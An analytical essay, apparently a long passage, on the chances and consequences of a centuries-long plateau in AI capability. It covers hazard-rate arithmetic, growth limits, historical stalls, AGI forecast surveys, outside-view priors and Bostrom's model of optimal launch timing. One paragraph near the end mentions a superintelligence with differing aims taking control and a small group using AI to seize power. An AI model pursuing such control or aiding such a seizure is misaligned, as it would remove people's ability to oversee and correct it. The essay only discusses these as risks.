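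Robin Hanson makes a similar calculation for the whole economy in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that world output doubles about every 24 years until it peaks in thirty years' time, then halves every 60 years. All the innovation after the peak would then equal what another 43 years of ordinary growth would have brought. A reader of another of his posts, *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, objected that innovation would slow but not stop. Some innovation would indeed happen every year, but if the yearly amounts keep shrinking, their total can still be finite. Bostrom's conjecture holds only if such a slow decline counts as research "effectively" stopping.

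His point that every route must fail is strongest when the routes fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI each have a 50 percent chance of running into a permanent barrier. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all three routes fail is about 13 percent. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that one shared cause blocks all three, while each route's total chance of failure stays at 50 percent and the remaining risks are independent. The chance that all three fail rises to about 32 percent. A shortage of researchers, money or computing power could be such a shared cause, but anything that relieved the shortage would reopen several routes at once.

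The larger limitation of Bostrom's argument is its timescale. He asks doubters whether they really think a difficult technology will not exist even in 10,000 years, and says he is not much concerned at this point with how long things take. He could be entirely right even if human-level AI did not arrive until 2400. For anyone interested in the next two centuries, a delay that long matters almost as much as a permanent barrier.

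Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the distant future, and they expect some major transformation relatively soon because technology and society are changing so quickly. But they concede that the present civilisation may be more durable than people think, since it might be good at avoiding catastrophes and radical breakthroughs might prove elusive. They think it at least as possible that people overestimate its durability because they live inside it.

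### Persistence in numbers

A hazard rate is the chance per year that a state of affairs ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance that a plateau lasts at least t years is

P(t) = (1 − h)^t.

| Hazard rate per year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
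| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 61 percent | 22 percent | 0.7 percent | Practically zero |
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 5 percent | 0.004 percent | Practically zero |

At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a plateau would probably last 300 years but would almost certainly end within 10,000. Someone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion about the very long run can therefore still expect a plateau of several centuries. But for an even chance of lasting 300 years, the hazard can be no higher than about 0.23 percent a year, or one in 430.

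Nobody knows the hazard rate, and this uncertainty makes a long plateau more likely than the average rate would imply. Suppose the annual hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The chance of lasting 300 years is the average of 74 and 5 percent, or about 39 percent, whereas using the average hazard of 0.55 percent would give only 19 percent. The estimate should also change as time passes. If the plateau survived its first century, the lower hazard would have become about 71 percent likely. The chance of two more centuries would then be about 62 percent, so people living at that point would have good reason to expect the plateau to continue, even if people at its start did not.

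No constant hazard above zero allows a plateau to last for ever. The chance of that is the endless product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…,

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. As long as no single year makes the end certain, the product stays above zero only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. Bostrom makes this point in words about recurrent collapse, which he thinks must eventually end unless the yearly chance of escape falls to zero quickly enough.

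Even if the hazard, the chance that the plateau ends in a given year, keeps falling, the plateau may still be certain to end eventually. It can last for ever only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total. Suppose the hazard is 1/(100 + t) after t years, so that it starts at 1 percent and falls to half of that after 100 years and a tenth after 900. The total grows slowly but without limit. The plateau has about a 25 percent chance of lasting 300 years, a 1 percent chance of lasting 10,000 and no chance of lasting for ever. If the hazard instead starts at 1 percent and halves every fifty years, the total is about 0.73, and the plateau has a little under an even chance of never ending.

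If the number of researchers keeps shrinking, the yearly chances of a breakthrough could add up to a finite sum. Suppose the chance is 1 percent in the first year and, like the number of researchers, falls each year to 99.5 percent of the previous year's level. The yearly chances then add up to 2, and the probability that nobody ever makes the breakthrough is e^(−2), or about 13 percent. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of unfinished research. A shrinking research force is the most believable way for a plateau to become permanent without a world government, but the calculation leaves out every other way a plateau could end and requires the population to keep shrinking for many centuries.

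### Karnofsky's limit on growth

Someone might instead expect today's world to continue indefinitely, with the economy growing by about 2 percent a year. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, shows that it cannot:

1. Growth of 2 percent a year for 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is now.
2. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms.
3. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in 8,200 years, even at the speed of light.
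4. Each available atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's whole world economy.

Energy sets an earlier limit. The physics blog Do the Math calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky reports that some readers found his conclusion obvious, while others asked why creativity could not keep improving life without using more material. The second group has a fair point about the next few centuries, since a song or medicine can be better without containing more atoms. But such improvements seem much less likely to keep multiplying the value of each atom forever.

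Karnofsky infers that growth must eventually fade, explode or collapse. He does not think fading is the most likely outcome, because economic growth has accelerated greatly over several thousand years. A curve that the researcher David Roodman fitted to that history reaches infinity this century, and Karnofsky takes this as a sign that growth could accelerate until it hits a physical limit. He acknowledges that people dispute whether it is the right curve. It fits the last 150 years badly, since income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year.

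Growth could also fade without any explosion. Suppose income per head grows by 2 percent this year and the growth rate halves every hundred years. After three centuries, people would be about 12 times as rich as now, and their income would be growing by 0.25 percent a year. Income would eventually level off at about 18 times its present level, far below the limit set by the number of atoms.

Jones's point that much recent growth came from temporary changes is one reason to take this path seriously, although a summary of his work on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, also gives reasons why growth might rise. Naudé (2023) goes further in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, arguing that Western countries are already in a "Great Stagnation", with declining innovation and entrepreneurship. Crawford disagrees in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, because new areas of innovation have opened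 up as old ones slowed down. If he is right, growth would fade later, but Karnofsky's limit would still apply.

Karnofsky's calculation therefore rules out an equilibrium in which the economy keeps growing at 2 percent for many thousands of years. It does not rule out a plateau with fading growth, and it is little help in judging the next 300 years, when even steady 2 percent growth would stay far below the limit. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he responds to readers who made a similar objection by saying that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would. This perspective helps show how unusual the present is, but such an observer would hardly notice a plateau of three centuries.

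### What ended earlier stalls

Past stalls give some idea of what makes one last. AI has had two, known as AI winters, and each lasted roughly a decade at most. In the mid-1970s, governments cut research funding after early programs did less than promised. In the late 1980s, companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Neural networks, the method behind today's systems, took longer to recover. Most researchers dropped them around 1970, a smaller group revived them in the 1980s, and they became dominant only after 2012, when graphics chips designed for video games made large networks cheap to train.

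Computers kept improving through both AI winters because businesses and households were buying them for other purposes, so researchers who returned to old ideas had far more computing power to try them with. A new winter might last longer, because AI companies now buy so many advanced chips that a fall in their spending would also slow chip development. But current AI already earns revenue and helps researchers write code, which the systems of 1974 did not.

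Airliner speeds have stalled for much longer. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised about as fast as airliners do today. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster takes much more fuel. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few routes earned enough to cover its costs, and the United States banned supersonic passenger flights over land. Airlines preferred to make flying cheaper. AI could stall in the same way if each improvement cost far more than the last and customers were content with cheap, adequate systems. The comparison is weak on incentives, because a faster airliner saves each passenger a few hours, while an AI that could do research without people might be worth more than all the airlines together.

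Nuclear power shows how cost and fear can hold back a technology that works. Its share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent now. Construction became more expensive in many countries, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened the public, and gas was often cheaper. The obstacles were not purely technical, since France was getting most of its electricity from reactors within about twenty years of deciding to build them. A serious AI accident could slow the adoption of AI in a similar way. But gas can replace the electricity from reactors, while advanced AI might have no substitute in war or research.

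Whole societies have also changed slowly for centuries. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan kept internal peace and restricted contact with foreigners for more than two hundred years. Farming, trade and literacy advanced, but the country did not industrialise. The United States sent warships in 1853 to demand access to Japan's ports, and within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen. Bostrom describes this pattern, in which outside competitors end a national stall. A worldwide plateau would have no outsiders, which would help it last. But many governments and companies would be able to pay for research, and Tokugawa Japan had nothing comparable to today's millions of researchers.

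A hazard rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because people remember stalls that lasted and forget those that ended within a year or two. But the cases do suggest why some stalls last longer than others. Airliner speed stalled for so long because customers had little to gain from going faster. The AI winters ended fairly soon because some people still wanted better AI and the tools kept improving. An AI plateau would probably be more like the winters, unless the tools stopped improving too.

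### Ways out of a plateau

A new method could end an AI plateau in any year, and it might become easier to find over time. If the price of computing fell by only 10 percent a year, an experiment that costs $1 billion today would cost about $27,000 after a century. Thousands of groups could then try ideas that only a few companies can afford to test now. Whoever found a better method could also run it immediately on a large stock of cheap machines, so a long plateau might end abruptly. If progress in chips stalled along with AI, few groups could afford these experiments, and a new method would remain harder to find.

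Brain emulation would not require a new idea about intelligence. As Bostrom describes it, researchers would scan a human brain in fine detail, use software to reconstruct its network of neurons, and run the network on a powerful computer. With a better scan and more computing power, they would need less understanding of how the brain works. Once one emulation worked, copying it would take minutes or hours, and the supply of skilled workers could grow explosively.

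Brain emulation is still far off. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and one of an adult fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons in 2024. Between those dates, the size of the largest mapped brain doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, so mapping one would take about another 80 years at the same pace. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two data points, and a working emulation requires more than a wiring diagram. Forty years after mapping the worm, researchers still cannot reproduce everything it does. But even if emulating a human brain takes three times as long as estimated, it would arrive within a plateau of 300 years.

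Biological enhancement would work more slowly, because each generation takes decades to grow up and start doing research. It could still have a large effect, because a small rise in the average of an ability greatly increases the number of people at the top. If the ability follows a bell curve, raising its average by one standard deviation would make a level now reached by one person in 30,000 about 43 times as common. Nobody has shown how to do this safely, and many countries would probably restrict it. Drugs that slowed ageing might meet less resistance and would let experienced researchers work longer.

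A plateau could also end in collapse or extinction, without an AI transition. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but never recover from, so survivors might eventually rebuild an industrial society and reach the same plateau again. They would probably start without today's computers or trained researchers, and replacing both could delay any better AI for generations.

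The yearly chances of these exits add up. If a new method, brain emulation, biological enhancement and catastrophe each had a 0.1 percent chance of ending the plateau in any year, the plateau would have about a 30 percent chance of lasting 300 years, compared with 74 percent if only one of them were possible. A shrinking research force would make all of the first three less likely, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

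## How likely a long plateau is

No one has published a survey that directly covers how likely a plateau is to begin. Forecasters have instead asked people when AI will reach some level of ability, or how fast the economy will grow. The answers relate to four different events.

| Event | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities stall by 2030 | Progress stops, perhaps for only a few years |
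| No AGI by 2050 | AI could improve every year and still fall short |
| No AGI by 2100 | A long plateau, but also a ban or a collapse |
| AGI arrives without transforming the economy | Capabilities need never stall |

People often cite a forecast of one event as evidence about another, which makes the disagreement look larger and more confused than it is.

### A stall by 2030

The closest published figure comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 47 percent chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario and a 14 percent chance that it would best match a "rapid" one, which leaves 39 percent for the "slow" scenario.

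The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, but they must have thought a stall less likely than that, perhaps much less. They had no scenario in which progress stopped, so a stall would have matched the slow one best. Several more years of modest progress would fit it too. The best systems had roughly reached its level of programming by spring 2026, but it also includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes.

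Genewein and colleagues give no probability for a long plateau. They think the present pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) about a thousandfold. But they think current methods might equally reach their natural limits by then.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small October 2026 survey about those methods, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Of these, 52 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 percent said AGI already exists or could arrive within five years. The two shares add up to 118 percent, so at least 18 percent of respondents must have said both. The 52 percent therefore can't all be counted as expecting a long plateau.

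### No AGI by 2050 or by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

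Panel members estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 percent. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by each conditional chance gives a rough forecast:

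| By the end of | Chance given arrival before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI | Chance of no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 percent | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| 2050 | 50 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| 2065 | 75 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 2100 | 100 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |

On these figures, there is a 60 percent chance that AGI will not have been developed by 2050 and a 20 percent chance that it will not have been developed by 2100. If 2050 passed without AGI, the chance of reaching 2100 without it would rise from 20 percent to 33 percent (0.20 divided by 0.60).

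This calculation is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question need not be the person with the median answer to the other. Take three invented panel members:

| | AGI by 2100 | By 2050, if it arrives by 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 percent | 80 percent | 76 percent |
| Ben | 80 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| Carla | 40 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |
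| Median | 80 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40 percent, but the three people's own estimates for 2050 have a median of 20 percent and an average of 39 percent. For the real panel, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too high or too low, and only each member's pair of answers would show which.

The 20 percent for "no AGI by 2100" also covers outcomes other than a capability plateau. It includes bans, collapses, and worlds where a company or army has AGI but never sells it. It also includes worlds where an AGI is public but most of the panel refuses to call it one.

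### Two dates from the same researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and about 10 percent replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

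The survey's main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2061 in the first survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. But their most recent estimate for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2098.

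The later date, for full automation of labour, is a forecast of when automation will be feasible. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* quotes the instruction given with both survey questions, "Think feasibility, not adoption." An occupation counts as automatable once someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone uses them. Many readers misread the date as a forecast of slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

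AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs. Grace also meant "task" broadly enough to cover a whole occupation, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, but they are 56 years apart. Grace and her coauthors do not know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wordings may explain part of it. Citing 2042 as the researchers' forecast of AGI, or 2098 as their forecast of diffusion, overstates how precise the answers are.

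The 2023 estimates also assume that science continues undisrupted, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) state in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The estimated 50 percent chance by 2047 would be lower if it accounted for possible wars and bans.

AI Impacts avoids the problem of combining medians by using each respondent's whole forecast. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analyst fits a curve to them, then combines the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that both steps involve judgement. Three points only loosely constrain a curve in the distant future, so the method is more informative about 2045 than about 2100.

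### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, are much earlier. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with more than 1,800 forecasters on each question. Both questions resolve on a set of specific tests rather than on whether AI can do people's jobs. A system might pass those tests years before it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, so the 2032 and 2050 forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind moved from about fifty years away to about five, even where the tests included robotics.

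The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly forecasts steps towards automated AI research. In April 2026 its members estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. The group also worked on Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviews a yearly survey designed partly to track whether events are following a path like the one in *AI 2027*. Near-term questions like these can show within a year or two that a fast forecast is failing, but they give almost no information about whether the world could still lack AGI in 2100.

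### AGI in an ordinary economy

The economists' survey is the most direct evidence on this possibility. In its rapid scenario, AI in 2030 surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, performs like a highly competent chief executive and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so high cost cannot explain a weak effect on the economy.

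Even in this world, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.5 percent in the economists' all-things-considered forecast. The economy would be 25 percent larger than in that forecast, but growth would be far below even the 6 percent that some writers use as the threshold for a transformation. The economists expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62.6 percent, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI. They expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

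Their reasons included slow diffusion, ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Some also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, but this reason is weak here because none has had machines that could do most of its work. Some economists may never have fully imagined the scenario and just adjusted their usual forecast upwards. But the economists' 80 percent interval for growth in 2050 was wide, from 1 to 7 percent.

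Erdil and Besiroglu are much less confident that growth would stay ordinary. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises them as giving roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The two forecasts cover different periods, so both could be right if growth took off after 2050. The other half of Erdil and Besiroglu's probability also includes unusually fast growth that falls below their threshold for explosive growth, such as 12 percent a year.

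More evidence about AI capabilities may do little to settle this disagreement. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights the finding that differences between the AI capability scenarios accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts. Nearly all of the variance remained among respondents who were imagining equally capable AI. An economist who forecasts 2.5 percent growth may therefore expect very capable AI, so it is wrong to cite such a forecast as doubt about the technology.

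The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35 percent chance to an impact like electricity's, 24 percent to one like agriculture's and 11 percent to one comparable to the rise of humans. The Industrial Revolution changed life more than electricity did, so the top two levels are the nearest match for a decisive transition. By that reading, the experts gave about a 65 percent chance of no decisive transition by 2040. Their confidence in this had fallen slightly since the summer of 2025, and superforecasters' confidence had fallen about twice as much.

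### The case for several more decades

In 2025, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made one of the more careful cases for longer timelines. His median estimate was about twenty years until AI could do every job a person can do from home, with a 30 percent chance of this happening within ten.

He began by asking which trend to extrapolate. Benchmarks do not measure how much work AI can replace, so he used the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and estimated how large it would be once AI did all remote work:

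1. American workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for about 46 percent of wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests roughly $30 trillion worldwide.
3. Other countries have fewer remote jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a fairly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. Internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth slowed about tenfold.

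Nvidia has since grown faster than the straight line implied. Fortune reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, or about $385 billion a year, roughly double the level a year earlier. Reaching $20 trillion a year would take 5.7 more doublings, which at one a year would happen around 2032. If the next doubling takes a year and each later one takes longer, as in Erdil's middle forecast, revenue would reach $20 trillion in about sixteen years, around 2042. This very strong period for AI has therefore made his forecast date only a few years earlier, because nearly all of the delay comes from the slowdown he expects later.

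One weakness of this method is that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what AI produces. AI could be much further from replacing workers than the revenue suggests if buyers are wasting their money, or closer if cheaper chips do the same work.

Erdil also gave only a 10 percent chance in the following decade that AI would speed up its own algorithmic progress tenfold without much more computing power. He expected the need for experiments and real-world data to hold it back. He also expected AI's advantage in cost and speed to shrink as it took on work that evolution had prepared people for. He noted that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that agents could then do. However, he thought growth would accelerate dramatically once AI had automated much of the economy, so he did not expect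 a lasting plateau.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. When a model learns to predict text, it gets feedback on every word. In reinforcement learning, it may work for hours and learn only whether the final answer was right, so it gets much less information from the same computing power. Companies could still make large gains by scaling up reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase makes training much more expensive. In 2026 Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", though nobody can check this yet. A slowdown in 2028 would support his argument, but it wouldn't make AGI unlikely by 2050.

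Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves and plan with that knowledge, and he is trying to build such a system himself. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, while warning that it could take much longer, although people often cite him as evidence that AGI is many decades away. If he is right about language models, the stall would be short if his own approach works but could be long if it fails.

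### How well forecasters have done

The main argument against these longer timelines is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for a forecasting tournament. The superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts gave them 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it that month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

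The current panel has had similar trouble. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest tasks AI could complete with 80 percent success on METR's benchmark would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above 3.1 hours, so even at one doubling every eight months, half the recent pace, AI would reach it in under a year.

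This record is a reason to expect AGI earlier, though it is hard to say how much earlier. Suppose everything takes half as long as the panel expects. The conditional median moves from 2050 to 2038, and the conditional 75th percentile from 2065 to about 2045. The chance of no AGI by 2050 then falls from 60 percent to less than 40 percent. But the chance of no AGI by 2100 need not change much. Someone who puts that chance at 20 percent probably thinks AI may lack something essential, and faster progress on software tasks does not rule that out.

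Forecasters may not make the same mistakes about jobs that they made about benchmarks. AI did much worse on OpenAI's real research tasks than on METR's tests, and the panel defines AGI in terms of real work. The Olympiad result is also a famous surprise, and people remember surprises better than predictions that came true on time.

### What the outside view says

Another way to judge the chance of AGI is to look at how often research projects of this kind succeed, ignoring the details of current systems. Davidson did this in 2021 with "semi-informative priors", which use only a few facts, such as when the research began and how long it has gone on without success.

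In a simple version, researchers start in 1956 with a 1-in-300 chance of success in the first year. Each failure suggests that the problem is harder than it seemed, so after n failed years the chance for the next one is

1 / (300 + n).

After 70 years of failure, from 1957 to 2026, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1 in 370. The chance of no AGI in the next N years is 369 / (369 + N), which gives a 6 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 17 percent by 2100. Davidson also tried counting researchers and computing power instead of years, which raises the near-term chance because both have grown fast. His central estimate was about 20 percent by 2100, with a range of roughly 5 to 35 percent.

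The outside view and the expert panel therefore give almost opposite answers, with an 80 percent chance of no AGI this century on one side and 20 percent on the other. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would take to get from one to the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if AGI is coming by 2100 / how likely it is if AGI is not).

A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4, and an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1. Raising the chance from 20 percent to the panel's 80 percent requires the progress made since 2021 to be 16 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives this century as in one where it does not. If it is only four times as likely, the chance rises to 50 percent.

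Scores in mathematics, coding and puzzle games have risen together because the same models and training methods improved all of them, so new records in these areas are not independent evidence that AGI is coming. Three independent pieces of evidence, each 2.5 times as likely if AGI is coming, would give a combined likelihood ratio of almost 16. If the records count as one such piece, the chance of AGI rises only to 38 percent. A jagged plateau would also have begun with superhuman proofs and excellent code, so those results distinguish the two worlds less well than they seem to.

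Still, a factor of four is probably too low. AI now measurably speeds up parts of its own development, and the field has attracted a lot of money and many researchers. Both make later success more likely, but a count of failed years doesn't include either. The simple version of the prior would give the same forecast today if AI had made no progress since 1956, which is a good reason to give it less weight as evidence accumulates.

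### Observations that would change the odds

The strongest evidence of a long plateau would be several years of flat results while companies kept multiplying the computing power they used for training. A stall during a financial crash or a safety pause would be much weaker evidence, because its cause would be obvious and temporary. Suppose three such years of flat results despite growing budgets were five times as likely in a world without AGI this century as in a world with it. The panel's 20 percent chance of no AGI by 2100 would then rise to about 56 percent.

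Some signs that once looked decisive are now weaker evidence about how likely a long plateau is. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company called a 40-hour task horizon an important benchmark and guessed that it was perhaps five doublings away. GPT-6 Astra had reportedly reached about that level by November 2026, at least on tasks with checkable answers. A better test from the same interviews is whether an AI can propose a new training method and show that it works at large scale. One clear case would weaken the idea that only people can supply the missing breakthrough, and it would be stronger evidence than another year of rising scores.

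Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone expecting a long wait should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. But people still supervised that work, and the figure came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. An outside audit that found a share above half would lower the chance of a long plateau much more than another company announcement would. A long plateau would become more likely if the share stalled at 40 or 50 percent for several years because people still had to choose the research questions.

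Only economic data can show whether the economy would stay ordinary after AGI. If AI met the panel's definition and productivity was still growing by less than 3 percent a year a decade later, the economists would look right. Several years of growth above 5 percent with a shrinking workforce would be strong evidence against their view, provided the growth wasn't a recovery from a recession.

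## Whether a plateau would be good or bad

A long plateau would keep people from both the benefits and the dangers that only much better AI could bring. Whether that would be good overall depends on whose interests count, how long the plateau lasts, and how dangerous the world already is without superintelligence.

### What people would lose and what they would avoid

For people now alive, the largest loss would probably be medical. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, nearly 1.9 billion would die during a thirty-year plateau. Superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by speeding up research on ageing, although ordinary medicine would prevent some too. The loss of wealth would matter less, because ordinary growth makes people several times richer within a century.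 Humanity could also lose a much larger future, in which its descendants settle other star systems.

In return, people would avoid losing control to a superintelligence whose aims differed from theirs. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. People would also be less exposed to a sudden seizure of power, in which a small group uses the first superintelligence in place of the soldiers and officials that a coup normally needs. A plateau would protect less well against this than against loss of control, since a government can run mass surveillance with AI far below the human level.

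### People now alive

A person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom adopts this view in his 2026 paper and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, then lengthens the average life if

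(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

People could also wait while researchers made AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. The table gives the results for three speeds of safety research.

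| Chance of catastrophe today | Falls 1 percent a year | Falls 10 percent a year | Falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20 percent | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

A plateau would last longer than any of these delays. With Bostrom's death rate, about 53 percent of people now alive would die during a thirty-year plateau. Even if the plateau ended in a perfectly safe transition, people now alive would do no better on average than if someone launched superintelligence today with a 51 percent chance of killing everyone. If the plateau lasted three centuries, nearly all of them would miss the benefit entirely.

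Better medicine during the plateau would change this. Bostrom considers a case in which medicine cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without full AGI. Waiting fifty years would then lead to as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now, and most people could wait for safety research to finish. A plateau with excellent medical AI could therefore be much better for people alive today than one in which medicine stalled too.

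The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom thinks those who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay. Assuming that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last lengthens it. Discounting later years also lengthens it if life after the launch is no better than now.

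Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so in Bostrom's model his age alone would incline him towards an early launch, but he thinks the race might kill him before he is 65.

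The models are based on the person-affecting view, which leaves out too much to settle what anyone should do. Bostrom says in his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective but set that analysis aside. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

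### Everyone who could ever live

Bostrom had examined the impersonal view two decades earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has about 10¹³ stars and each could support 10¹⁰ people, then every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. If future people could run as software on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

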